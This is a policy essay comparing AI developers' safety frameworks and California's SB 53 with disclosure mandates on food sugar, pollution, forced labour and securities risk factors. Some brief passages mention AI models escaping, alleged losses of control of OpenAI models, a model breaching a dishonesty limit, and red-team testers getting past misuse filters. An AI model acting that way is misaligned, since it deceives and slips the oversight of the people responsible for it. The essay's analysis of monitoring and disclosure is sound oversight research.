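Sugar per 100 grams means the same thing on every packet, and a manufacturer can often change the amount within months. Frontier safety frameworks, by contrast, are mostly prose, and each developer writes its own thresholds.

In safety frameworks, the closest equivalent to a Chilean warning label is a risk tier, such as "High" or "Critical" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A tier is short and easy to compare, and it changes abruptly at a threshold. But each developer defines its own tiers, as if every cereal maker chose its own sugar limit. One company's "High" may be another's "moderate", so a customer who picked the model with the lower rating might get the more dangerous one.

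A score on a common test would work better. The MASK honesty test comes fairly close, since outsiders can run it on a released model, but it covers only one kind of misbehaviour. There is no such test of whether a company would notice a model escaping.

Even a good common score might not put off buyers the way a sugar warning does. Few people want extra sugar once they know about it, whereas a software company can take a high score for hacking ability as a sign that the model is good with code. A score for the strength of the safeguards would give buyers a clearer reason to prefer one developer, but it is harder to produce.

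Developers might still respond without pressure from buyers, because a law that makes them summarise risk assessments gives them a reason to do those assessments properly. This may be the most promising comparison, since a developer knows far less about its model's dangerous abilities than a cereal maker knows about the sugar in its cereal. But food labels provide the least evidence for this kind of response.

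### What bunching below a capability threshold would look like

The only numerical line that every developer faces under California's law is the computing threshold of 10^26 operations. Bunching there would mean several models trained with slightly less than that amount and very few with slightly more. Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold is not evidence of bunching, because it does not specify how far below they were, and a company has reason to keep training costs down even without a threshold.

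Bunching below a capability threshold would be more worrying. Suppose a framework requires expensive safeguards for any model that completes at least 50 percent of a set of biological weapons tasks, and new models score 46, 48 and 49 percent. The developer might have removed dangerous material from the training data, much as a food company takes out sugar. Or it might have tested the models less thoroughly or rewritten the tasks.

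Weak testing does not have to involve a deliberate lie. A model's score depends on how much help the testers give it, such as better instructions, extra tools or more attempts. If the developer tries five reasonable ways of running the test, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of giving a score below 50, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83 percent

A developer that reports only the most convenient result has stayed under the threshold without making the model any safer. Holden Karnofsky has remarked on the pressure to declare that models lack dangerous capabilities, which suggests that developers are tempted to do this.

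A developer's response will probably depend on the capability, much as food companies responded differently for yogurt and cookies. Few customers need detailed help with dangerous viruses, so a developer can remove some of that knowledge and still have a product to sell. Hacking skills are harder to remove, like the sugar in a cookie, because the skills used to find a flaw in a program are much the same as those used to fix it. Developers are therefore more likely to reduce the danger in biology and to argue about the test or the threshold in cybersecurity.

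Readers cannot tell from published scores alone whether a model is safer or its test is weaker. Repeat measurements can help settle this, as they did in Gujarat, where auditors' pollution readings bunched just under the limit. An outside evaluator could rerun a developer's test, giving the model as much help as a determined attacker would. If the score rises from 49 to 65 percent, the developer has not made the model safer.

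## Disclosing a policy compared with disclosing a measured result

Policy disclosure describes what an organisation intends to do and how it has organised the work, while result disclosure gives a measured figure of what happened. A restaurant discloses a policy when it posts its cleaning schedule and a result when it posts its inspection score. Most of a frontier safety framework is policy disclosure, covering matters such as who approves a release and how the developer protects a model's weights. Outsiders can try to reproduce a test score that a developer publishes, but most of a framework contains no such figure.

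Cereal makers, mines and restaurants mostly had to disclose results. Evidence from those mandates is a poor guide to frontier frameworks unless disclosing a policy also changes conduct. Environmental and social reporting is a good place to check this, because lawmakers have required disclosure of both policies and results there.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Since the late 1980s, the US government has published factories' reports of their toxic pollution in the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell by nearly half over roughly the first decade. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, calls the inventory perhaps the most studied pollution disclosure rule and notes that other researchers credit it with a dramatic decline in toxic emissions.

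The published decline almost certainly overstates what disclosure achieved. Air monitors did not always confirm the falls that factories reported, and the rules on who must report can exaggerate progress even when every factory is honest. A factory that uses a listed chemical for a purpose such as cleaning generally has to report it only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. If a factory cuts its use of a solvent from 10,200 pounds to 9,900, and its releases from 5,100 pounds to 4,950, its releases fall by only 150 pounds. But the published total falls by 5,100 pounds, because the factory no longer has to report the solvent.

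Congress also tightened the limits on toxic air pollution in 1990, so factories would have cut some of their releases even without having to publish them. The effect of disclosure is hard to separate from the effect of these limits because the inventory covered large factories across the whole country at once, and few of them had measured their releases before it began.

### Greenhouse gases in the United States and Britain

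Greenhouse gas reporting allows better tests. In 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began requiring more than 6,200 industrial plants to measure and report their emissions, which made up about half of the country's total. The agency first published the figures in January 2012, so two years of emissions were measured before the public could see any of the data.

Tomar compared these American plants with Canadian ones, which had disclosed their emissions since 2004, and estimated that publication cut the American plants' emissions by 7.9 percent. The American plants' owners increased their capital spending, which suggests that they paid for cleaner equipment, and the plants did not simply produce less or move work abroad.

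Managers probably cut emissions because they compared their plants with similar ones. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from customers, investors or the general public. Plants that looked dirty beside their peers in figures already public at the time tended to cut emissions more afterwards. Newer figures, which managers could not yet have seen, did not predict the cuts. Plants also cut more if their owners often looked up rivals' financial filings. Managers may have worried about future laws as well, since the effect was larger in states whose senators favoured action on climate change.

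Measuring emissions and reporting them privately to the EPA had no significant effect. This counts against the idea that developers will become safer merely because a law makes them assess their own models, and against relying on confidential reports alone. But it was not a strong test. Most plants had no public record of their emissions before 2010, so Tomar had to estimate the earlier figures statistically, and the reporting programme set no emissions limit, so a private report could not have revealed a breach.

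The 7.9 percent estimate depends on Canada being a fair comparison. Cheap shale gas was replacing coal in American power stations in those years, which could explain part of the fall, even though Tomar allowed for separate trends in each industry. The shift to gas would not easily explain why the cuts followed the published comparisons between plants.

In Britain, a 2013 rule required listed companies to state their total greenhouse-gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 British companies with about a hundred listed elsewhere in the EU from 2009 to 2018. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8 percent relative to the others', with no significant change in their gross profit margins.

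As with the American mining rule, much of the information was already public. The EU's carbon market published verified emissions for each site it covered, but readers had to work out which company owned which site. Downar and colleagues measured the fall in emissions from those site records, so flattering annual reports could not have produced it.

Only 24 companies in the sample were under the rule, so a few big ones could shift the average. Anything else that happened to British firms after 2013 would also look like an effect of disclosure. The same regulations also made companies report on other environmental matters, human rights and the diversity of their staff. Downar and colleagues left out power stations, because Britain had raised the price those stations paid for carbon in the same year, but they could not rule out that companies had shifted emissions outside Europe. The estimate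 has also changed a good deal since an earlier draft, in which Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2020) put the fall at 14 to 18 percent.

Two studies with different weaknesses both arrived at about 8 percent, which is reassuring, although the match is partly a coincidence. Tomar estimated the effect of releasing new facts, while the British study estimated the effect of adding up facts that were already available.

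### Social responsibility reports in China

In 2008 China required companies in one Shanghai and one Shenzhen stock index to publish reports on corporate social responsibility. Such reports usually mix policies with figures. HKUST Business School's *CSR When Companies Pay and Society Benefits* (2019) describes research by Yi-Chun Chen, Mingyi Hung and Yongxiang Wang, who followed these companies from 2006 to 2011 and compared them with others.

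Chen, Hung and Wang report in *The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities* that companies' profitability fell after the disclosure rule took effect, even though it did not require them to spend anything on corporate social responsibility (CSR). Downar and colleagues, summarising the same research, say that waste water and sulphur dioxide emissions fell in the cities where the companies were located.

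The fall in profits is evidence that companies changed more than their wording, since rewording alone would have cost them little. The evidence on pollution is less direct because it covers whole cities, so some of the improvement may have come from factories that never filed a report. Local officials may also have been tightening pollution controls in the same cities for other reasons. Because the reports disclosed both policies and measured results, the study cannot separate their effects.

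Another Chinese study suggests that the choice of what companies must disclose can have harmful side effects. During a national campaign against poverty, only some companies had to report their contributions. Jiang, Kang and Liang (2024), in *The Externalities of ESG Disclosure*, found that these companies gave more to poverty relief but also polluted more. Pollution rose more at companies that were short of money or faced strong competition. Presumably the companies paid for the donations partly by spending less on pollution control.

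### A law that lets companies answer "nothing"

The closest precedent for SB 53 is an older Californian law about forced labour. The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 took effect in January 2012. It covers retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have worldwide receipts above $100 million, which came to about 1,700 companies in 2015. Each must say on its website "to what extent, if any" it does the following about slavery and human trafficking among its suppliers:

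- checks its supply chain for the risk, and whether it uses an outside party to do so;
- audits suppliers, and whether the audits are independent and unannounced;
- requires direct suppliers to certify that their materials comply with the law;
- holds its own employees and contractors to account;
- trains the managers responsible for buying.

A company that does none of this can comply by saying so, according to the California Department of Justice's guide for covered companies, *The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act* (2015).

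The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act has weaker enforcement than SB 53, because the Attorney General can only ask a court to order a company to comply. The state's first enforcement effort came more than three years after the act took effect. MSK's *California Transparency in Supply Chain Act Update* (2015), a law firm's note to clients, describes it as about 100 letters asking companies how they were complying.

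Rachel Birkey and colleagues, in *Mandated Social Disclosure*, examined the websites of 105 large retailers in the first ten days after the act took effect. Eighty-seven had posted a statement, and 78 of those covered all five subjects. The researchers gave one point for a general remark on a subject and two for a fuller account, so a statement that covered every subject in general terms scored 5 out of 10. The average score was 5.67. Fifty of the 87 statements had no full account of any subject, and only four had one for every subject. Almost half of the retailers also lacked the required link on their home page. Birkey and colleagues concluded that the response was more symbolic than substantive.

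Companies also did poorly in a separate rating of their statements. The average score for conduct was 31 percent, and only 14 percent of companies scored 70 percent or more (Supply Chain Management Review's *New Report on Slavery in the Supply Chain Focuses on California*).

Guoman She, an accounting researcher at the University of Hong Kong, studied what companies did after the act. According to HKU Business School's *Power to the Stakeholders*, covered companies did more to check on their suppliers, whose human-rights performance improved by 15 percent and who had fewer labour-law violations. Some companies dropped bad suppliers or took on better ones. The effects were stronger where campaign groups were monitoring a company, where more of its large shareholders cared about social issues, and where its suppliers were in countries with a higher risk of abuse.

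Ratings of human-rights performance often give credit for written policies, so the fall in violations is probably the better evidence, but it may have had causes other than the act. As Birkey and colleagues point out, three disasters at clothing factories in Pakistan and Bangladesh killed more than 1,600 workers in the years after the act took effect. These disasters gave large retailers a good reason to look harder at their suppliers, with or without the act. Dropping a bad supplier also doesn't help its workers if the supplier finds another customer.

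Yu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs and Vertical Integration*, found that covered companies became more likely to buy businesses in their supply chains, especially suppliers. The chance of such a purchase in a given year rose by 1.4 percentage points; the average chance across the whole sample was 3 percent. The companies also outsourced less. Yu found no similar rise in their purchases of businesses outside their supply chains, which is evidence that the pattern didn't simply reflect a takeover boom in California, where most of them had their headquarters.

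### How symbolic statements and better practice can both be real

Birkey graded the text that companies had posted in the first days of January 2012, while Guoman She followed their conduct over several years. A disclosure that a lawyer wrote to meet a deadline reveals little about the company's purchasing two years later.

Fear of lawsuits may have caused both the vague wording and the better practice. Yu describes lawsuits that customers brought after the act. In 2015, customers accused Costco of knowing about slave labour in its supply of Thai prawns and not telling them. In 2019, customers objected to Nestlé calling its cocoa sustainably sourced when, they alleged, child slaves had harvested it. A company that fears such a lawsuit has a reason to say little on its website and to drop suppliers that could embarrass it.

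Averages can also hide a disclosure law's effect on conduct. Suppose that nine of ten companies post a bland statement and change nothing, while the tenth, which campaigners are watching, halves the abuses among its suppliers. Someone reading all ten statements would conclude that the law had failed, but if the companies started with equal numbers of abuses, the total would have fallen by 5 percent.

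I don't think Birkey's result proves that the act did nothing, or that Guoman She's proves that the wording did not matter. The act required unusually definite answers. A company had to say if its audits were not independent and unannounced, and a campaigner can compare that answer with a rival's. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. A rule closer to the older act would require the developer to say whether an outside evaluator had tested the model before release, even if none had.

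The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 works in much the same way. Companies with a turnover of at least £36 million must publish an annual statement, which may say that they have taken no steps. Some of the pressure has again come from outsiders, and Yu gives the example of the electronics company Amphenol. In 2018 KnowTheChain, which campaigns against forced labour, argued that Amphenol complied with neither the British act nor the Californian one, and gave it 9 points out of 100. Shareholders then proposed that the company disclose more.

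### When readers reward a bad result

A measured result is not always more useful than a policy. The Dodd-Frank Act makes listed American companies report whether their products contain tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold from the Democratic Republic of Congo or nearby countries, where the trade can fund armed groups. *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains* (Maciá, 2023) studied the reports for 2014 to 2016.

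Companies whose reports implied a higher risk of funding the conflict had higher revenues and share returns than those whose reports implied a lower risk. The number of companies reporting a higher risk also rose. Maciá suggests that customers and investors may have treated an awkward admission as a sign that the company was honest, or that it put profit first. Successful companies may also have had larger supply chains, and so more to admit.

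A nonprofit had scored a smaller group of companies on their procedures for checking minerals and their commitments. Companies with good scores had higher revenues in the following quarters. Maciá infers that asking about processes may work better than asking about outcomes when readers can easily misread a bad outcome. The nonprofit's scores probably mattered as much as the type of information, since few customers would have read the original filings.

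### The European mandate that grew until lawmakers cut it back

The European Union went furthest in requiring both kinds of disclosure. A 2014 directive made roughly 11,000 listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees report on their social and environmental policies and on the results. Its replacement, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, would have extended the duty to about 50,000 companies. The new directive's detailed standards contained more than a thousand possible items of information.

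The first companies reported under the new rules in 2025. That February, the European Commission proposed exempting about 80 percent of the companies covered, mainly to cut their costs and make them more competitive. In April the EU gave companies that had not yet started reporting two more years to begin. In December the European Parliament and national governments agreed to require reports only from companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, and the change became law in early 2026.

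Ben-Shahar and Schneider wrote that lawmakers almost never remove disclosure requirements, so the EU's rollback is an exception. It does not show that the reports had failed to change conduct, because most of the companies had never had to file one. The EU had extended a duty designed for large companies to many smaller ones, and increased what each had to report, before anyone could show what the extra reports achieved.

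California's air regulator, by contrast, approved rules in February 2026 requiring large companies to publish their greenhouse-gas emissions, with the first reports due that August (Environmental Defense Fund's *California approves rules for landmark corporate climate disclosure program* (2026)).

The cost of reporting is less likely to undo the frontier AI laws, because they apply to only a few very rich companies. A lower computing or revenue threshold would increase that risk, since start-ups would have to write many of the same documents with far fewer staff.

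### Policies and results in a frontier framework

There is a good reason why frontier frameworks consist mostly of policies. The result that matters most is whether a model causes a catastrophe, and a clean record says little about an event that is both rare and terrible. If a developer's practices carried a 5 percent chance of catastrophe every year, which almost everyone would consider far too high, the chance of five clean years would still be:

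0.95^5 ≈ 77 percent

Outsiders have to judge a developer by its precautions and its smaller failures. Results are useful mainly when readers can compare them with a policy. For example, watchdogs caught xAI's breach because they had both the company's limit on model dishonesty and its model's score.

SB 53 already requires disclosure of some results, as risk-assessment summaries. The table lists the usual subjects of a framework, each with a figure that could accompany it. Two of the suggested figures, on human review and the number of staff with access, adapt Charnock and colleagues' questions about internal models.

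| Subject | Typical policy | Possible result | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Which abilities trigger extra safeguards | Test scores, with the number of attempts | The developer may test weakly |
| Protection against misuse | Which safeguards apply at each level | Share of hired attackers' attempts that succeeded | The developer may hire weak attackers or give them little time |
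| Security of model weights | Who may have access | Number of staff with access | One careless person can be enough for a theft |
| Internal use | When staff must supervise a model | Share of changes to the training system that a human expert reviewed | Reviewers may approve changes without reading them |
| Outside assessment | When outsiders may test a model | Number of releases they tested, and for how long | They may have seen an early version or had limited access |
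| Incidents | Who investigates and how fast | Number of incidents, and time taken to notice each | Careful developers find more |
| Reviews and publication | Dates for updates and reports | Number of deadlines missed | Developers can choose easy deadlines |

The rate of human review can be high even when reviewers spend little time on each change. For example, a reviewer who approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each.

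#### Evaluation outcomes

Test scores are the easiest results to publish, because developers already produce them. They mostly measure what a model can do, not how well the developer controls it. A model with alarming hacking skills and strong safeguards could be safer than a less capable model with none, so readers need a separate figure for the safeguards.

Scores also become less informative as models improve. Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting certain tests of AI research and programming at every major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first, but they note that the best models may be close to the maximum score on these tests. If two models both score 98 percent, the test can't show which is more capable. A developer that switches to a harder test should report results from both tests for a while, because readers may otherwise mistake the lower score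 for a sign that the model is safer.

#### Incident counts

Incident counts are the closest equivalent to the workplace injury counts that mining companies report, but developers have much more freedom to decide what qualifies as an incident. A common definition would make it easier to judge allegations such as California's that OpenAI publicly disclosed only some of its losses of control.

Even honest counts can rank developers in the wrong order. Suppose that developer A has 40 incidents in a year and detects 90 percent of them, while developer B has 100 and detects 20 percent:

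A reports 40 × 0.9 = 36 incidents

B reports 100 × 0.2 = 20 incidents

Developer B looks safer because its worse monitoring catches fewer incidents. An outside team could partly fix this by staging incidents without warning and publishing how many the developer noticed.

The number of incidents also depends on how much the agents are used. If a developer's agents have 30 incidents in 10 million hours of work one year and 45 in 30 million hours the next, the count has risen by half but the rate has fallen by half. Both figures are worth publishing, because the rate shows whether the agents are becoming more reliable and the total shows the public's exposure.

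#### Missed deadlines

A missed deadline is hard to dispute, and outsiders can often check it without access to the company, as they did with xAI's late framework and Google's missing model card. A yearly list would show how many promised documents, reviews and safeguards were delivered on time.

A developer that sets itself ten deadlines and misses two would look worse than one that sets none. A developer can also meet a deadline with a document that contains almost no information. It would help if the law fixed the most important dates. It would also help if developers had to list late safeguards separately from late paperwork, because a security measure that arrives a week after the model may be too late to stop a theft, while a system card that arrives a week late is only an annoyance.

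## Boilerplate and overload in securities filings

A company can meet every disclosure deadline and still tell its readers almost nothing. Researchers can study how this happens in American securities filings, because thousands of companies have answered the same questions every year for decades and computers can compare their wording. The main filing is the 10-K, a listed company's annual report to the SEC. Its list of "risk factors", things that could hurt the business, has a history much like that of frontier safety frameworks. Companies could choose whether to publish one until 2005, when the SEC began requiring one from most of them.

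### Why companies write boilerplate

Boilerplate is standard wording that would be equally true of most firms. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) quotes a typical example, a company's warning that it depends on its senior managers and would suffer if they left. Almost any company could print that warning, so it doesn't help an investor choose between companies.

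In *Carrot or Stick*, Nelson and Pritchard (2014) describe how managers and lawyers usually paste in last year's wording and then revise it for anything new. Writing a new sentence takes more work than copying an old one, and it may show competitors where the company is weak or damage a manager's career. Lawyers also have reason to fear a statement that no other company makes, because it can be wrong in a way nobody has thought about. Deleting an old warning is risky too, since the danger might materialise the following year.

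American law gives specific warnings more protection than vague ones, but that matters only to a company that expects to be sued. Nelson and Pritchard estimated each listed company's chance of facing a shareholder class action in a given year. The median was 0.7 percent, while the average for the most exposed tenth was 13.1 percent. Suppose a lawsuit would cost $50 million and a carefully written warning would halve that cost. The warning would then be worth:

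Most exposed tenth: 0.131 × $50 million × 0.5 ≈ $3.3 million a year

Median company: 0.007 × $50 million × 0.5 ≈ $0.2 million a year

The $50 million figure is invented, but the gap between the two results does not depend on it. A vague warning costs most companies nothing and will probably never come before a judge.

### How annual reports grew

Dyer and colleagues analysed 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 companies filed between 1996 and 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. They counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that was extremely common across companies that year, and as "sticky" if it repeated an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report. Both kinds of text roughly tripled. In the typical report, 29 percent of the words were in boilerplate sentences and 67 percent were in sticky ones. These measures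 are rather strict, since they count a long, otherwise informative sentence as boilerplate or sticky if it contains just one such phrase.

A computer program sorted the text into 150 topics by finding words that tend to appear together. Three topics grew far more than the rest, and each followed a new rule:

| Topic | Rule behind it | Growth in median length |
|---|---|---|
| Fair value, or what an asset would sell for today | An accounting standard, SFAS 157 | About 4,300 words |
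| Internal controls over financial reporting | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act | About 2,200 words |
| Risk factors | The SEC's 2005 mandate | About 2,100 words |

No other topic grew by as much as 600 words. Dyer and colleagues attribute virtually all of the growth in annual reports to these three topics, which seems too strong. The three increases add up to about 8,600 words, only a third of the rise in the median report, although medians for separate topics need not add up to the median for the whole. But each topic jumped in the year its rule took effect, which supports a link with the rules. Changes in companies' size, complexity and exposure to lawsuits did not explain the trend.

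Companies for which a rule was less relevant often wrote about the subject anyway, and their text was especially generic and repetitive, though they adapted their fair-value text to their circumstances more than the rest of it. This is fairly good evidence that a mandate produces boilerplate when it makes a company write about something it has little to say about, but weaker evidence that readers were worse off. Dyer and colleagues cite earlier research in which share prices were slower to reflect the information in long or repetitive reports, but they did not test this. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, also warns against drawing strong conclusions from any one of Dyer and colleagues' findings.

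### How many people download the reports

Companies file their reports through EDGAR, the SEC's public database, which records each request for a filing. Using these records for 2003 to 2012, Loughran and McDonald found in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (2017) that investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after it was filed. The median company had nine requests on the filing day, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Who reads financial reports* (2018). Loughran and McDonald conclude that investors generally don't research companies' underlying businesses.

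The SEC's records miss investors who read the same reports through Bloomberg or another data service, so that conclusion probably goes too far. The count also depends on how researchers remove downloads by computer programs, and Ryans compares three methods in *Using the EDGAR log file data set*. Some of these programs may work for large funds, so removing them can exclude real readers. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* that companies avoid words that algorithms score as negative, which suggests that companies care about such readers.

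A report can affect a company's share price even if few people read it, because one fund manager who reads it and trades on it can move the price for everybody. *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR* found that use of the SEC's filing database helped share prices reflect news about earnings.

### Changed wording that investors missed

If a company normally copies last year's text, a change suggests that something has happened. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) tested this with American annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014. They compared each report with the same company's report from a year earlier and ranked companies by how much the wording had changed. They calculated the return from buying shares in the companies whose wording had changed least and betting against those whose wording had changed most.

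This strategy would have earned up to 7 percent a year more than standard models of share returns predict. It would have earned over 22 percent using changes in the risk factors alone, although that estimate is much less precise. Share prices did not react when companies filed the altered reports, but moved over the following months as the underlying news came out.

One of their examples is Baxter International, a medical products company that filed its report for 2009 on 23 February 2010. The previous year it had warned of possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and food into a patient's bloodstream. In the new report it warned of "substantial additional charges" and mentioned the pumps nearly three times as often. The share price hardly moved for two months. The New York Times reported in late April that regulators were tightening their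 rules on infusion pumps, and in early May that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20 percent in the two weeks around those articles.

The changes in wording predicted returns because managers knew about problems before investors did and had a legal reason to mention them. Shareholders usually sue over bad news that a company left out, so lawyers add a warning when a problem grows. Cohen and colleagues classified 86 percent of the changes as negative in tone, and the positive ones predicted good returns.

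Investors apparently failed to compare each year's report with the previous one. Companies print last year's revenue beside this year's but rarely do the same for warnings. When more investors downloaded both years' reports together, the price reaction was larger on the filing date and smaller later. This makes inattention a convincing explanation, though trading patterns found in past data often weaken afterwards.

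*Lazy Prices* therefore complicates the case against boilerplate. Most of the text contained nothing new for investors, but because so much was repeated, a new sentence was meaningful to anyone who looked for it. New sentences were harder to find by eye in longer reports. Companies could have solved much of the problem by marking their changes, as lawyers do when they exchange drafts of a contract.

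### Whether specific wording helps

*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how specific companies' risk factors were, using a program that picks out details such as names, places, dates and amounts. "We buy 80 percent of our chips from one factory in Taiwan" would score higher than "we depend on a few suppliers", which contains no such details. The market reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts were better able to assess those companies' risks.

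Companies with more to lose from informing competitors wrote less specifically. Frontier developers have the same reason to be vague, and specific details could also help attackers. The findings are correlations, and may arise because companies with real news both write more specifically and move the market more. The program counts details but doesn't measure whether they are important or true.

Experiments avoid the first of these problems, because researchers decide who sees which text. In *Fruitless effort*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave non-professional investors a generic description of how a company managed its risks, a specific one, or none. The specific description made them judge the company more favourably than no description did. Frontier frameworks contain similar descriptions, so this finding gives developers a commercial reason to be specific. But a detailed account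 of a weak safeguard might also reassure readers who can't tell that it is weak.

The type of detail also matters. In another set of experiments, *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*, specific wording made people more willing to invest when the text focused on the causes of a risk. They seemed to feel that the risk was understandable.

### Risk factors before and after the mandate

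In 1995 Congress gave companies a legal incentive to describe their risks. It worried that fear of lawsuits was stopping managers from publishing forecasts, so it created a legal protection called a "safe harbour". A company whose forecast turns out wrong can avoid liability if it published "meaningful cautionary statements" about what might cause a different result.

The act does not define "meaningful", but Congress's accompanying report said that boilerplate would not be enough. Courts have since refused protection where warnings were cursory or too cryptic for an average investor to understand. In another case involving Baxter, a court objected that the company's warnings had stayed the same while its risks changed. However, a company can be protected without having listed the particular risk that made its forecast wrong.

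In 2005 the SEC began requiring most listed companies to include risk factors in their annual reports, which it had previously only encouraged. It asked for plain language and discouraged boilerplate, but did not specify which risks to cover.

Nelson and Pritchard used this change to study what happens when a voluntary disclosure becomes mandatory. They followed 181 companies that had been at high risk of a shareholder lawsuit and 112 that had not, from 1996 to 2010. The first group already had a good reason to write careful warnings, so the mandate should have affected the second group more.

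To measure copying, they broke each year's risk factors into every sequence of three consecutive words. The resemblance between two years is:

number of sequences in both years ÷ number of different sequences in either year

Identical texts score 1. If a framework changes "we test models before release" to "we test models after release", the two versions share one three-word sequence, "we test models", out of five different ones, so the score is 0.2. In a long document, one changed word would barely affect the score. Risk factors from two different companies typically scored about 0.02.

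| | Companies likely to be sued | Companies unlikely to be sued |
|---|---|---|
| Median length before the mandate | 265 words in 1996, then rising steadily | Never above 600 words |
| Median length after | 6,602 words by 2010 | Rose sharply in 2005, but still typically less than half as long |
| Resemblance to the previous year | About 0.61 over the whole period | About 0.77; fell in 2005, then quickly recovered |
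| Readability | Better before the mandate; perhaps slightly worse after it | Improved substantially after the mandate |

If two years' texts are equally long, a score of 0.77 means that about 87 percent of the sequences carried over, and a score of 0.61 means that about 76 percent did. Even the companies most at risk from a court that disliked boilerplate were copying most of their warnings.

The mandate clearly made companies at low risk of a lawsuit write more, and more readably. Annual reports were getting longer anyway, but these companies' risk factors also grew relative to their managers' discussion of results, from about a tenth of its length to about half, the same proportion as at higher-risk companies. There is little sign that the mandate worsened the disclosures of companies that had been writing them voluntarily. The gap in copying between the two groups was no longer statistically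 significant once Nelson and Pritchard excluded 2005 and allowed for other differences between the companies.

It is less encouraging that filings later came to resemble earlier ones again. The mandate led companies that had written little or nothing to produce a lot of new text in 2005, but they largely reused that text afterward.

Nelson and Pritchard also examined whether the length of risk factors predicted a company's risk. Before the mandate, among companies likely to be sued, those with longer risk factors had more volatile share prices over the following year, and their shares moved more sharply with the whole market. Among other companies, longer risk factors were associated, if anything, with lower volatility. After the mandate, length predicted higher volatility in both groups but no longer predicted sensitivity to the market in either, so disclosures from companies that had long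 disclosed voluntarily may have become slightly less informative. Word count is a crude measure of information, but Nelson and Pritchard's measures of copying and readability did not improve the predictions.

This is the nearest precedent for SB 53, which made publishing frontier frameworks mandatory. It suggests that the law will matter most for developers that published little before it, and may change less for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had reasons to publish.

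The comparison has limits. Many of the companies that wrote little before 2005 may have had fewer risks to describe, whereas a developer that says little about a powerful model may be the one that most needs to explain itself. The SEC can also review an annual report and ask for more detail, while California has no similar routine process for improving frontier frameworks.

The study also helps explain why filings keep growing. Companies added warnings when their risk of a lawsuit rose but did not remove any when it fell. Keeping an existing warning costs a company almost nothing. Nelson and Pritchard give the Year 2000 computer bug as an example of a risk that companies delete only once it is obviously irrelevant.

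### A safe harbour for specific safety commitments

SB 53 has no equivalent reward for being specific. Its good-faith exception protects a reasonable statement that turns out to be wrong, whether or not the developer explained what might make it wrong. A legislature could add a safe harbour for developers that explain this.

A developer that predicts its filters will block nearly all requests for help with a biological weapon would get no protection from warning that "no safeguard is perfect." It would qualify for protection if it disclosed that hired testers had got past an earlier version in nine hours and that nobody had tested the filters in Arabic. It would also have to update the warning when it learned more.

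Such a rule should cover predictions but not promises. A developer can promise to test a filter for two weeks even though it can't guarantee that the filter will work. If a warning that "testing may be shorter than planned" excused a broken promise, every framework would contain one. The state could instead encourage precise promises by reducing the fine for a developer that quickly reports its own breach.

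HKUST (2022) describes research showing that companies that had not disclosed their risks before disclosure became mandatory in 2005 published more forward-looking statements afterward, because their managers thought the new warnings made a lawsuit less likely to succeed. This makes it more attractive to require AI developers to publish the weaknesses of their tests, since they might likewise become more willing to say what they expect their next model to be able to do.

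But a safe harbour is only as valuable as the liability it removes. The companies that voluntarily wrote better risk factors were those facing a substantial chance of a large lawsuit. SB 53's fines are so small that protection from them is unlikely to persuade a developer to publish something embarrassing. To do that, the safe harbour would have to cover larger claims too, such as those under the Unfair Competition Law, or the fines would have to rise.

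The 1995 rule also encouraged longer disclosures. Among companies likely to be sued, the median list of risk factors became about 25 times longer in 14 years. A developer could respond to an AI safe harbour in the same way, by listing hundreds of dangers in the hope that a court would accept one of them as the relevant warning. A better rule would protect a prediction only if the relevant warning appeared beside it.

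Developers that sell shares to the public will also have to write risk factors for investors. The existing safe harbour for forecasts does not apply to statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so it would not cover forecasts in a developer's first prospectus.

### The SEC's cybersecurity rules

The closest securities parallel to SB 53 is a pair of SEC rules from 2023. One requires companies to describe in each annual report how they identify and manage cybersecurity risks, and how their directors and managers oversee that work. The other requires them to report a serious incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. SB 53 similarly requires both frameworks and incident reports, but its incident reports go to the state, whereas anyone can read an 8-K.

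The SEC approached these rules slowly, issuing guidance in 2011 and 2018. Jia's *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?* argues that this allowed companies to absorb the rules with little trouble. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) think the rules have worked, and also credit strong enforcement by the SEC. They say incident reports have become much more timely and easier to compare, and companies appear to be spending more on the problem.

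Strauss and colleagues' evidence is more persuasive about reporting than about security. Ransomware and other attacks gave companies reasons to spend more on cybersecurity with or without a rule, and the researchers do not compare covered companies with similar companies the rule does not cover. The word "material" also leaves companies considerable discretion, because an incident that managers judge unimportant to investors needs no 8-K, even if it endangered other people.

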